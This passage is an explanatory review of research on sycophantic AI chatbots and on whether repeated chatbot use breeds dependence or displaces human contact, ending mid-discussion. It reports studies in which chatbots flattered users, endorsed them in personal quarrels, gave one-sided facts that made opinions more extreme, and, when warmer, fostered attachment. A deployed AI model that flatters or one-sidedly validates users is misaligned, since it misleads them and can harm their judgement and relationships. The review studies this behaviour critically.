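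The researchers also gave the live conversations to the standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users at rates close to those of the sycophantic version. This check is imperfect because, after the first message, the conversations already contained the experimental chatbots' replies, which may have influenced the standard models' replies. But it suggests that the endorsing chatbot was fairly realistic and the condemning one was not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that criticism from chatbots would change how people judge their quarrels, but weaker evidence that chatbots make people judge them less well than they would alone.

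In a letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions their method. The main concern, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that popular online comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they are also likely to be sycophantic. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, sometimes all at once. They chose the judgements of outsiders with no stake in the conflict because people often expect an AI to be neutral. They leave open whether close friends would be more or less approving.

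Meng's point is about comparing chatbots with people, but it applies at least as much to the experiments. Someone who doesn't take a quarrel to a chatbot may well take it to a friend, who hears the same one-sided story and is fond of the person telling it. Few people have a friend who would tell them politely, over eight messages, that they had behaved unacceptably.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, made the missing comparison between sycophantic and neutral chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They made the neutral chatbot by having GPT-4o write an ordinary reply and then remove anything that validated or praised the user. In a three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one. To test whether this was because flattery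 had turned them against the people they had quarrelled with, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

This result is compatible with Cheng's. The simplest explanation is that much of the gap in Cheng's experiments came from criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, which included sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, gives some support for this. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one.

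The experiments also measured different things. For example, a woman might cancel dinner with a friend an hour beforehand because she is tired. A chatbot might persuade her that she was right to look after herself and owes no apology, but she might still understand why her friend is annoyed. She would then show the effect that Cheng and colleagues found without blaming her friend or failing to see his perspective.

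The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the 1,099 people were divided evenly between two chatbots, it would usually detect an effect of about d = 0.17 or larger, but could easily miss one of 0.1. It would almost certainly have detected an effect on blame as large as the one Cheng found on people's sense of being in the right.

The result does cast some doubt on Cheng and colleagues' explanation of their findings. In an exploratory analysis, they found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. They suggest that this narrows users' attention to themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused advice than the neutral one, but people's perspective-taking did not suffer in the experiment on conflicts. Perhaps people can consider the other person's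 perspective without being prompted, at least after a single conversation.

### Intentions and behaviour

Intentions reported minutes after one chat don't measure lasting tolerance of disagreement. Participants in Study 3 rated statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", which measure what people think they owe, not what they expect to do. The conflicts were also in the past, so some participants had probably apologised already, and others may have lost touch with the person.

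The researchers also couldn't easily have checked what people did later. After the experiment, they told everyone that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned in advance and wasn't a real judgement of their behaviour. They were right to do this, but it would probably have weakened any effect before participants next saw the other person. A better test of behaviour would recruit pairs of people who had recently quarrelled, give one of them a chatbot, and two weeks later ask the other whether they had received an apology.

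It is also unclear how many people in the live chat were wrong to feel in the right, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side. Some participants may apologise too readily, and a little endorsement could help them. In all four imagined conflicts, however, Reddit readers had blamed the poster, so the endorsing reply moved people away from the judgement of outsiders.

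Tolerance of disagreement also includes hearing opposing views and staying in a relationship despite conflict, but none of the three experiments measured either. The nearest longer-term evidence comes from the three-week trial, in which Ibrahim and colleagues measured intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be mistaken. They found practically no difference between users of the sycophantic and neutral chatbots (d = 0.01). The trial used situations in which the user had done or was considering something arguably unwise, so the sycophantic chatbot had many opportunities to cause harm. Three weeks may be too short to change a trait like humility, but the result is some reason to doubt that the effects of flattering conversations accumulate.

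### Political opinions and other decisions

Researchers have also studied disagreement through political arguments, using better comparisons. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, a second with one that questioned it, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked to GPT-4o about owning cats and dogs.

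People rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the chat. An opinion counts as more extreme the further it lies from the middle of the scale. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the affirming chatbot made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. The affirming chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, but each followed a single brief conversation.

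The two shifts in extremity are similar in size, so agreement and criticism each account for about half of the gap between the two chatbots. If personal conflicts worked the same way, flattery in Cheng's live chat would have raised people's sense of being in the right by about half a point, and criticism would have lowered it by the same amount. Personal conflicts may well work differently, because most people have heard the arguments about gun control many times but have never heard an outsider's opinion of their own quarrel.

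GPT-4o without special instructions, the version closest to what people actually use, did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that an ordinary chatbot may not entrench political opinions even when it is somewhat agreeable. However, a short conversation may not give a chatbot enough information to infer the user's views. Researchers at Penn State found that chatbots mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. A chatbot with access to months of someone's conversations could therefore be more sycophantic about politics than one without that history.

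The second experiment extended the tests to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 people and GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated two parts of sycophancy, validation and one-sided facts. Some chatbots gave facts when they agreed or disagreed, and others gave none. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation made conversations more enjoyable, but one-sided facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme.

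This finding may help explain what happens in personal conflicts. A chatbot has little information about a family quarrel beyond the user's account, but its reply can still focus on some parts of that account and ignore others. If a man mentions both his sister's teasing and the guests he left behind, a reply that discusses only the teasing is one-sided, much like a list of facts that all support gun control. If so, a company could remove the compliments and leave most of the influence in place.

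Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Someone who thinks they are unusually empathetic might be slower to suspect that they have hurt somebody. But the result may again depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with, because Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found no significant difference in such self-ratings between people who used its sycophantic and neutral chatbots.

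The most reassuring evidence comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, they used the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic one, or no chatbot before making each choice.

Chatting with the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned toward sharing a lot and people who leaned toward sharing little closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If sycophancy entrenched people, the two sides should have moved further apart. The effect was no weaker in moral decisions than in others. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not push them significantly further apart than if they had not chatted. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann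 surveyed, 82% predicted that AI advice would drive the two sides apart.

This seems to be because biased advice can still contain useful information. A chatbot that gives five arguments for a plan and three against it may mention one that the user hadn't considered. People's choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. According to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), the Financial Times' data editor has made a related argument that chatbots in general tend to move people toward mainstream opinion and expert judgement.

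Conlon and Schwardmann's result is strong evidence that agreeable chatbots don't always make opinions more extreme, but it is weaker evidence about quarrels. A chatbot can tell its user a lot about investing that the user doesn't know, but its only information about a quarrel is what the user has typed. The participants also had less to lose by changing their minds than people in a quarrel do, since it is easier to share a little more money than to admit having hurt a sister.

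### Whether people can discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people adjust for the sycophancy they expect. Suppose a chatbot rates every business plan two points too high out of ten:

chatbot's rating = true quality + 2

If a chatbot always rates plans two points too high, a user who knows this can subtract two and learn the true quality, so the flattery does no harm. If a new version adds four points, the same user still subtracts two and thinks the plan is better than it is. This fits two of the economists' results. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual reduced the benefit of its advice, and people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less.

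If this also holds for personal conflicts, warning people about flattery should help them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot in the same eight-message format as Study 3. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third repeated that warning and added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

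The label saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less (d between 0.11 and 0.18) and say they were less likely to use it again, but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. Because everyone in this experiment used a flattering chatbot, it tests only whether warnings weaken such a chatbot's influence, and does not retest Cheng's original finding.

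The warnings might still have had a small effect. The confidence intervals are consistent with a reduction of up to about d = 0.2 in how strongly people felt they were in the right, which would close only about a third of the gap of roughly 0.6 between the two chatbots in Study 3.

The warnings' failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply discount flattery. They may have already discounted what they could, and so learned nothing new from the label. Or they may not have known how much to discount, even with a warning. Someone who loses money on bad investment advice learns to be more sceptical, but someone who follows bad advice about a quarrel may never find out what would have happened if they had apologised. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, and the labels did not change that feeling.

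People may also fail to notice subtler forms of agreement. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports that participants in research by Sun and Wang often found a chatbot more authentic when its position on self-driving cars shifted slightly toward their own. Sun says people can often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect a gradual change of opinion in a neutral tone. Conlon and Schwardmann note that participants' attitudes to self-driving cars hardly changed, so this is evidence about trust more than about persuasion.

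### Chatbots that challenge or mediate

The same technology can also make people less sure they are right. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. People's belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

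This is much better evidence of lasting change than the experiments on personal conflicts provide. The chatbot answered each person's own evidence in detail, so the result also fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts move opinions more than validation does. But someone who gives up a false belief, such as that the moon landings were faked, may be just as intolerant of the next person who contradicts them.

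Challenging chatbots also have trouble keeping users. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the disagreeable chatbot as highly biased and the sycophantic one as unbiased, and consistently preferred the latter. Participants in an experiment are paid to stay, but people at home can close the app or switch to a more agreeable chatbot. A chatbot that makes people less extreme will do little good if those who most need it are the first to stop using it.

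The condemning chatbot in Cheng's experiments also challenged users, and people who talked to it were more willing to apologise than people who talked to the agreeable one. It would still make a poor adviser, because it took the same position whatever the user had done. It would have told even someone who had only been shouted at that they were in the wrong. To give useful criticism, a chatbot has to work out whether the user deserves it, which is difficult when it has only one side's account.

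An AI mediator can work with both sides of a disagreement. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one for political discussions and described it in *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and open discussion. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group could support, the members criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more than half the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

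The AI in this experiment still chose statements by predicting how much the members would like them, but because the members disagreed with one another, it couldn't succeed by telling one of them that the others were wrong. In the invented quarrel about the birthday dinner, a chatbot working this way would have received both the sister's account of the twelve guests and the brother's of the teasing. But Tessler's participants had volunteered to discuss public policy with strangers, whereas a brother and sister who aren't speaking would first have to agree to use the same chatbot.

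## Whether repeated use creates dependence

Most of the experiments on conflict ended after one conversation, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. Heavy use counts as dependence only if the desire to use the chatbot exceeds the enjoyment or benefit. A novelist may use a word processor for six hours a day without being dependent on it, because they enjoy or benefit from that time.

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure people get from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or carry on with it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed the idea partly through experiments on rats whose brains had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger. These rats would not eat, even with food in front of them, but they still liked sugar, licking their lips when a researcher put sugar water in their mouths. In addiction,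 people can want something they barely enjoy, as when a smoker gets little pleasure from the day's twentieth cigarette but still walks to the shop in the rain for another packet.

Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, so people who stop enjoying a television series stop watching it. If wanting grows while liking fades, losing enjoyment no longer leads people to cut back, so researchers treat this pattern as a sign of dependence. The pattern does not prove dependence, however. A couple married for twenty years may feel less excitement than they did at first but find it much harder to part, because they have come to understand and help each other. Researchers therefore also need to ask whether people get benefits other than enjoyment from a chatbot, such as better health or a feeling of being understood.

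### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk and colleagues measured all of these in their four-week trial of 2,028 UK adults. To control how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, they used a *steering vector*. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

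steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Adding the vector to the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, made relationship-seeking replies more likely. The multiplier λ sets the vector's strength and direction. The trial used the unchanged model (λ = 0), two relationship-seeking versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) and two relationship-avoiding versions (λ = −0.5 and −1).

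Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override them. In simulated chats, a user asked the chatbot midway to act like a close friend or like a tool. The instructed chatbots shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered ones hardly changed.

The vector also changed how much the model agreed with people. On tests of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants experienced. The warm versions were therefore probably more sycophantic too, and the trial doesn't show which quality participants responded to.

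Kirk and colleagues also assigned half the participants to discuss emotional topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and half to debate British policy. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. It shrank because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about three points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

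The main measure of wanting was how strongly participants agreed each Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. By the end, users of the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than users of the cold versions did. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to that intention a month later.

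The warm versions also made people feel 10 points better understood, but this feeling faded during the month, fastest with the warmest versions. People became sadder to part from the chatbot while feeling less understood by it, so the comparison with a long marriage does not hold.

Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5. They were lower for the warmest version, which put some people off, perhaps because it showed too much emotion for a machine or claimed to have had life experiences. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of 0.28. An ordinary assistant was therefore already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment, even though no one had designed it as a companion.

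Participants' emotional and social health did not improve over the month, according to standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection that they answered before and after. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects over a month. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more during each conversation, but this advantage also shrank.

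People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. However, they did no worse than people in the single-session trial, while the policy debaters did slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. This interpretation relies on comparing two trials, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. It would also be a little surprising if debating British policy for a month improved people's mental health.

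### Counting those who wanted it more and liked it less

Averages could hide a minority who grew dependent, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Liked the chatbot more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Sadder at parting over time | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Less sad at parting over time | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers call the 23% of people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less a sign of "dependency formation". They measured wanting by sadness at parting, and the classification uses only the direction of each change. A tiny rise in sadness and a tiny fall in liking are enough to be counted, so the 23% should not be read as the share of people who became dependent. Overall, 68% became sadder at parting and 41% came to like the chatbot less. If the two changes were unrelated, 28% would have shown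 both. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as the *number needed to harm*, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. The researchers' other figures imply that roughly 25% of people showed the pattern with a warm version and 21% with a cold one.

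A smaller number needed to harm means a larger effect. The number was 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who debated policy with a cold one. The rates were roughly 27% and 18%, a difference of 9.1 percentage points, or 1 in 11. Users of companion apps are more like the first group, so the larger effect may be closer to their experience.

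The statistical evidence for the combined effect is fairly strong (p = 0.002). For warmth alone it is borderline, because the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which tests for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. "Harm" may also be too strong a word for the pattern, since nearly one in five people who debated policy with a cold chatbot fitted it, and it seems unlikely that many of them were in trouble.

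### Whether sadness at parting means dependence

People can be sad when a holiday or a good novel ends without being dependent on either. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) used more demanding statements about AI companions. Participants rated whether they spent more time with the companion than they had intended, felt a growing urge to use it, and could see themselves becoming restless or irritable if someone prohibited it. Agreement with these statements would be much better evidence of dependence than sadness that something has ended.

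Kirk and colleagues also tried to observe behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Some participants may have done it out of politeness, and goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

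Pay may also explain part of the rise in sadness that occurred with every version. Participants earned £12 an hour, and their sadness rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, a daily routine and a source of income. Pay can't explain why sadness was higher with the warm versions, since everyone earned the same rate. Because the researchers told people to chat every weekday, they couldn't observe the most direct sign of dependence, which is using a chatbot more than intended. Outside a trial, people who get bored will usually stop, so those still using a chatbot after a month may be more attached to it than the average participant was.

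Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is much less capable than current chatbots. A better model gives people better reasons to come back, so it would be less worrying if they kept wanting to use it. But a better model may also be better at seeming to understand them. Giving the chatbot summaries of earlier conversations had little effect in this trial, but a detailed memory of a year of someone's life might have more.

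The trial also had no group that went without AI, so its finding that AI conversation as a whole brought no health benefit is much weaker than its finding that warmth brought none. The finding about warmth is solid for this model over one month.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

The other large trial of repeated use has the same gap. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each participant to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants decided how long to use ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum.

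Few participants became very dependent. The average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which covered distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. The assigned conditions made only small differences. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up slightly less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage weakened with heavier use. People who discussed personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

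Even the comparison between voice and text isn't purely random. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for someone using the expressive voice but above average for someone typing. If people who are prone to dependence also chat for longer, comparing users who spend the same amount of time makes typing look worse than it is.

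The result on personal topics seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues, who found that emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points. But the trials used different comparisons. Kirk's participants either discussed emotional topics or debated policy, while Fang's baseline group could talk about anything, including their troubles. Kirk's measure of reliance also included wanting to discuss "problems or decisions" with the AI between sessions. People who had spent the week discussing their own problems would naturally agree with that more than people who had debated policy.

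The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. This is a correlation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the people with the worst outcomes on average "were simply those who used ChatGPT the most", which readers could easily take to mean that heavy use caused those outcomes.

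Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial scores, so the finding doesn't just reflect lonelier people using ChatGPT more. But an event during the month, such as a breakup, could have made people both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Researchers could test whether heavy use causes dependence by assigning some people to use a chatbot for an hour a day and others for five minutes. Participants in this trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so few would normally be called heavy users.

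The companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), included far heavier users. The researchers defined power users as people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and compared them with randomly chosen users of the same feature. Software checked the conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names or seeking support, without any person reading them. The researchers found that most people's conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and that a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

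Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The small differences are a little surprising given how extreme the power users were, but some of them may simply dictate a lot of work, and people who answer a pop-up about their feelings toward ChatGPT may not be typical. As in the trial, heavy users had chosen to use ChatGPT heavily, so the analysis can't show the effects of heavy use.

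### How many users are attached

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people.

The estimate is uncertain because the behaviour is so rare. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If 1,000 of every million users were attached, and the software detected 800 of them but wrongly flagged 700 others, it would flag 1,500 people, or 0.15%, when the true rate was 0.10%. Nearly half of the people flagged would not be attached. The estimate could also be too low, since many people who depend on ChatGPT may say nothing revealing to it in a given week. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially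 as its methods improved.

Surveys produce much larger numbers when they ask about relying on chatbots for answers. Rainie and Anderson report that 39% of American users of language models said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT might be among the 39% without feeling attached to it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own reports of dependence did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time. Companies' usage logs and standard questionnaires may therefore miss people who think they have a problem.

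OpenAI's estimate is also weak evidence about companion apps. De Freitas describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. There was also a backlash when GPT-5 replaced ChatGPT's older model, but users showed weaker signs of loss.

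Some psychologists don't accept De Freitas's view that such bonds are attachments. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues, who concluded that none established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. For addiction, they looked for loss of control, use that crowded out other priorities, or continued use despite conflict and real harm, a standard that relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't meet.

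The review was not exhaustive, and the researchers had to reconstruct their list of studies after losing the records of their original search. But they are right that attachment and addiction are different. A widow could be deeply attached to a chatbot, talk to it for twenty minutes each evening and be better off for it. She would be dependent in the sense that matters here only if she kept wanting those conversations after they stopped doing her any good.

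### Newer follow-ups and a trial of giving up AI

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes a five-week experiment from 2024 in which researchers assigned 89 people to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk through personal struggles, manage stress and build an emotional connection with it. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment rose among those assigned the emotional conversations, but self-reported dependence didn't measurably increase in either group. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small increase, but it is still a good reason not to treat growing attachment as growing dependence.

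Suh and colleagues questioned 114 of these people again a year later. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use. This link was explained mainly by people using AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties, and much less by how often they used it. This was true even for people whose original motive was practical. For example, someone might start by asking for help with a spreadsheet and later ask how to deal with a frightening boss.

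These results are suggestive, but they partly follow from the questions. The scale of problematic use was based on one that counts turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will tend to score higher on it. The researchers also omitted two of the clearest signs of addiction from the scale, distress when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because they had asked about these elsewhere in the survey. They measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't show that it had grown.

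Researchers can also look for dependence by taking chatbots away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

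Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state, and the participants became slightly less lonely and saw more of other people. This suggests that most regular users are not dependent, since dependent users should have found the two weeks unpleasant. At least 214 of the 306 participants (70%) finished without a detected or admitted lapse. In Castelo's experiment, only about a quarter of the volunteers kept mobile internet off their phones for at least ten days out of fourteen. The comparison is rough, since Zhao and colleagues paid an $80 bonus for complying, and people without ChatGPT can still read maps and email.

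Two weeks after the trial, people who had given up AI for the full fortnight felt more competent and more in control of their lives than those who had given it up for a day, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Perhaps they had discovered they could manage without it. They also reported using AI considerably less. However, among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. Participants may have overstated how much they had cut down, or the records may have varied too much for a modest change to show. In Allcott's experiment on social media, the lasting reduction in use that indicated habit formation was only about 8%, and a change that small could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

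The people most dependent on chatbots were the least likely to take part, because Zhao and colleagues recruited only those who would accept $40 a week to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases posts by Reddit users who describe themselves as addicted. One talked to chatbots through whole nights before going to work, stopped writing the fiction they used to enjoy, and wanted to quit but put it off for a long time. Another, isolated by their job, kept deleting Character.AI and reinstalling it when the urge returned, feeling guilty each time. If these accounts are accurate, these users lost control of their chatbot use and let it crowd out other interests, which is much closer to addiction than anything the trials measured in their average participant.

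## Whether chatbots take the place of other people

The worry that chatbots take the place of other people combines three claims: that users spend less time with others, confide in them less, and come to find them less satisfying. Any of these could be true without the rest. A man could tell a chatbot about his troubled marriage instead of telling his friends, and still play football with them every Thursday. Or he could see his friends as often as ever but enjoy it less.

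*Displacement* means that users give a chatbot time or confidences they would otherwise have given to people. Researchers cannot observe what a user would have done without the chatbot, so they estimate it from a comparison group. Several studies seem to conflict because they used different comparison groups.

### Time with other people

The best evidence that chatbots reduce contact between people comes from a trial by Zhao and colleagues, whose participants mostly used them for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Even so, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks reported more in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and less loneliness (by 0.10) than people who gave them up for a day. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

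In short daily surveys, the two-week group also reported dealing with more people each day and spending more time socialising, though the average difference in socialising time was not statistically significant. Both gaps widened over the two weeks. The two groups' working hours barely differed, so the extra time did not come from working less.

Some participants said they had asked other people for help they would normally have got from AI, such as recipes from relatives or brainstorming with colleagues. A woman who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken, instead of ringing her mother, also misses any family news her mother would have shared. However, only 7.7% of the participants who described their fortnight mentioned asking people instead of AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

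Zhao and colleagues found that people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer gained more from stopping, but that daily hours of use made no difference to the effect on loneliness. If chatbots reduced contact simply by taking up time, the people who used them for the most hours a day should have gained the most. The results fit the idea that people gradually lose the habit of asking one another for things. The evidence is weak, because participants estimated both their daily hours and how long they had had an account.

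The trial has two other weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see people. Also, 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If those who dropped out of the one-day group were unusually sociable that fortnight, losing them would make giving up AI look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but no adjustment can account for every reason people leave a study.

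Flattery may have little to do with this effect. A chatbot that gives good cooking times can replace a call to one's mother whether or not it flatters the user. In their three-week trial of 1,364 US adults, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had four conversations a week about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic version spent about as much time with other people as users of the neutral one (d = −0.03).

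This result is compatible with Zhao's. Ibrahim's two groups used a chatbot equally often, so comparing them separates the effect of flattery from the effect of using a chatbot at all. If both trials are right, people who use an assistant with no flattery would still see slightly less of other people.

People who use chatbots for company could be affected differently. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively, used them for companionship, or told them personal things more readily reported spending less time with others in person. The associations were between −0.14 and −0.17, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

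The researchers write that reduced contact mainly explained the link between engagement and lower well-being, but their estimates suggest that it explained less than half. For intensity of use, the part of the link that runs through contact is the association between use and contact (−0.17) multiplied by the association between contact and well-being (about 0.15). A further −0.06 remains after accounting for contact:

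share explained by contact = (0.17 × 0.15) / (0.17 × 0.15 + 0.06) ≈ 30%

The remaining link was not statistically significant, which means the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero, not that it was zero.

The researchers also can't tell whether chatbots reduced in-person contact, because they asked about it only in the second survey and so couldn't measure any change. The main links are between chatbot use, contact and well-being in that same survey, and a recent move to a new city, for example, could have affected all three.

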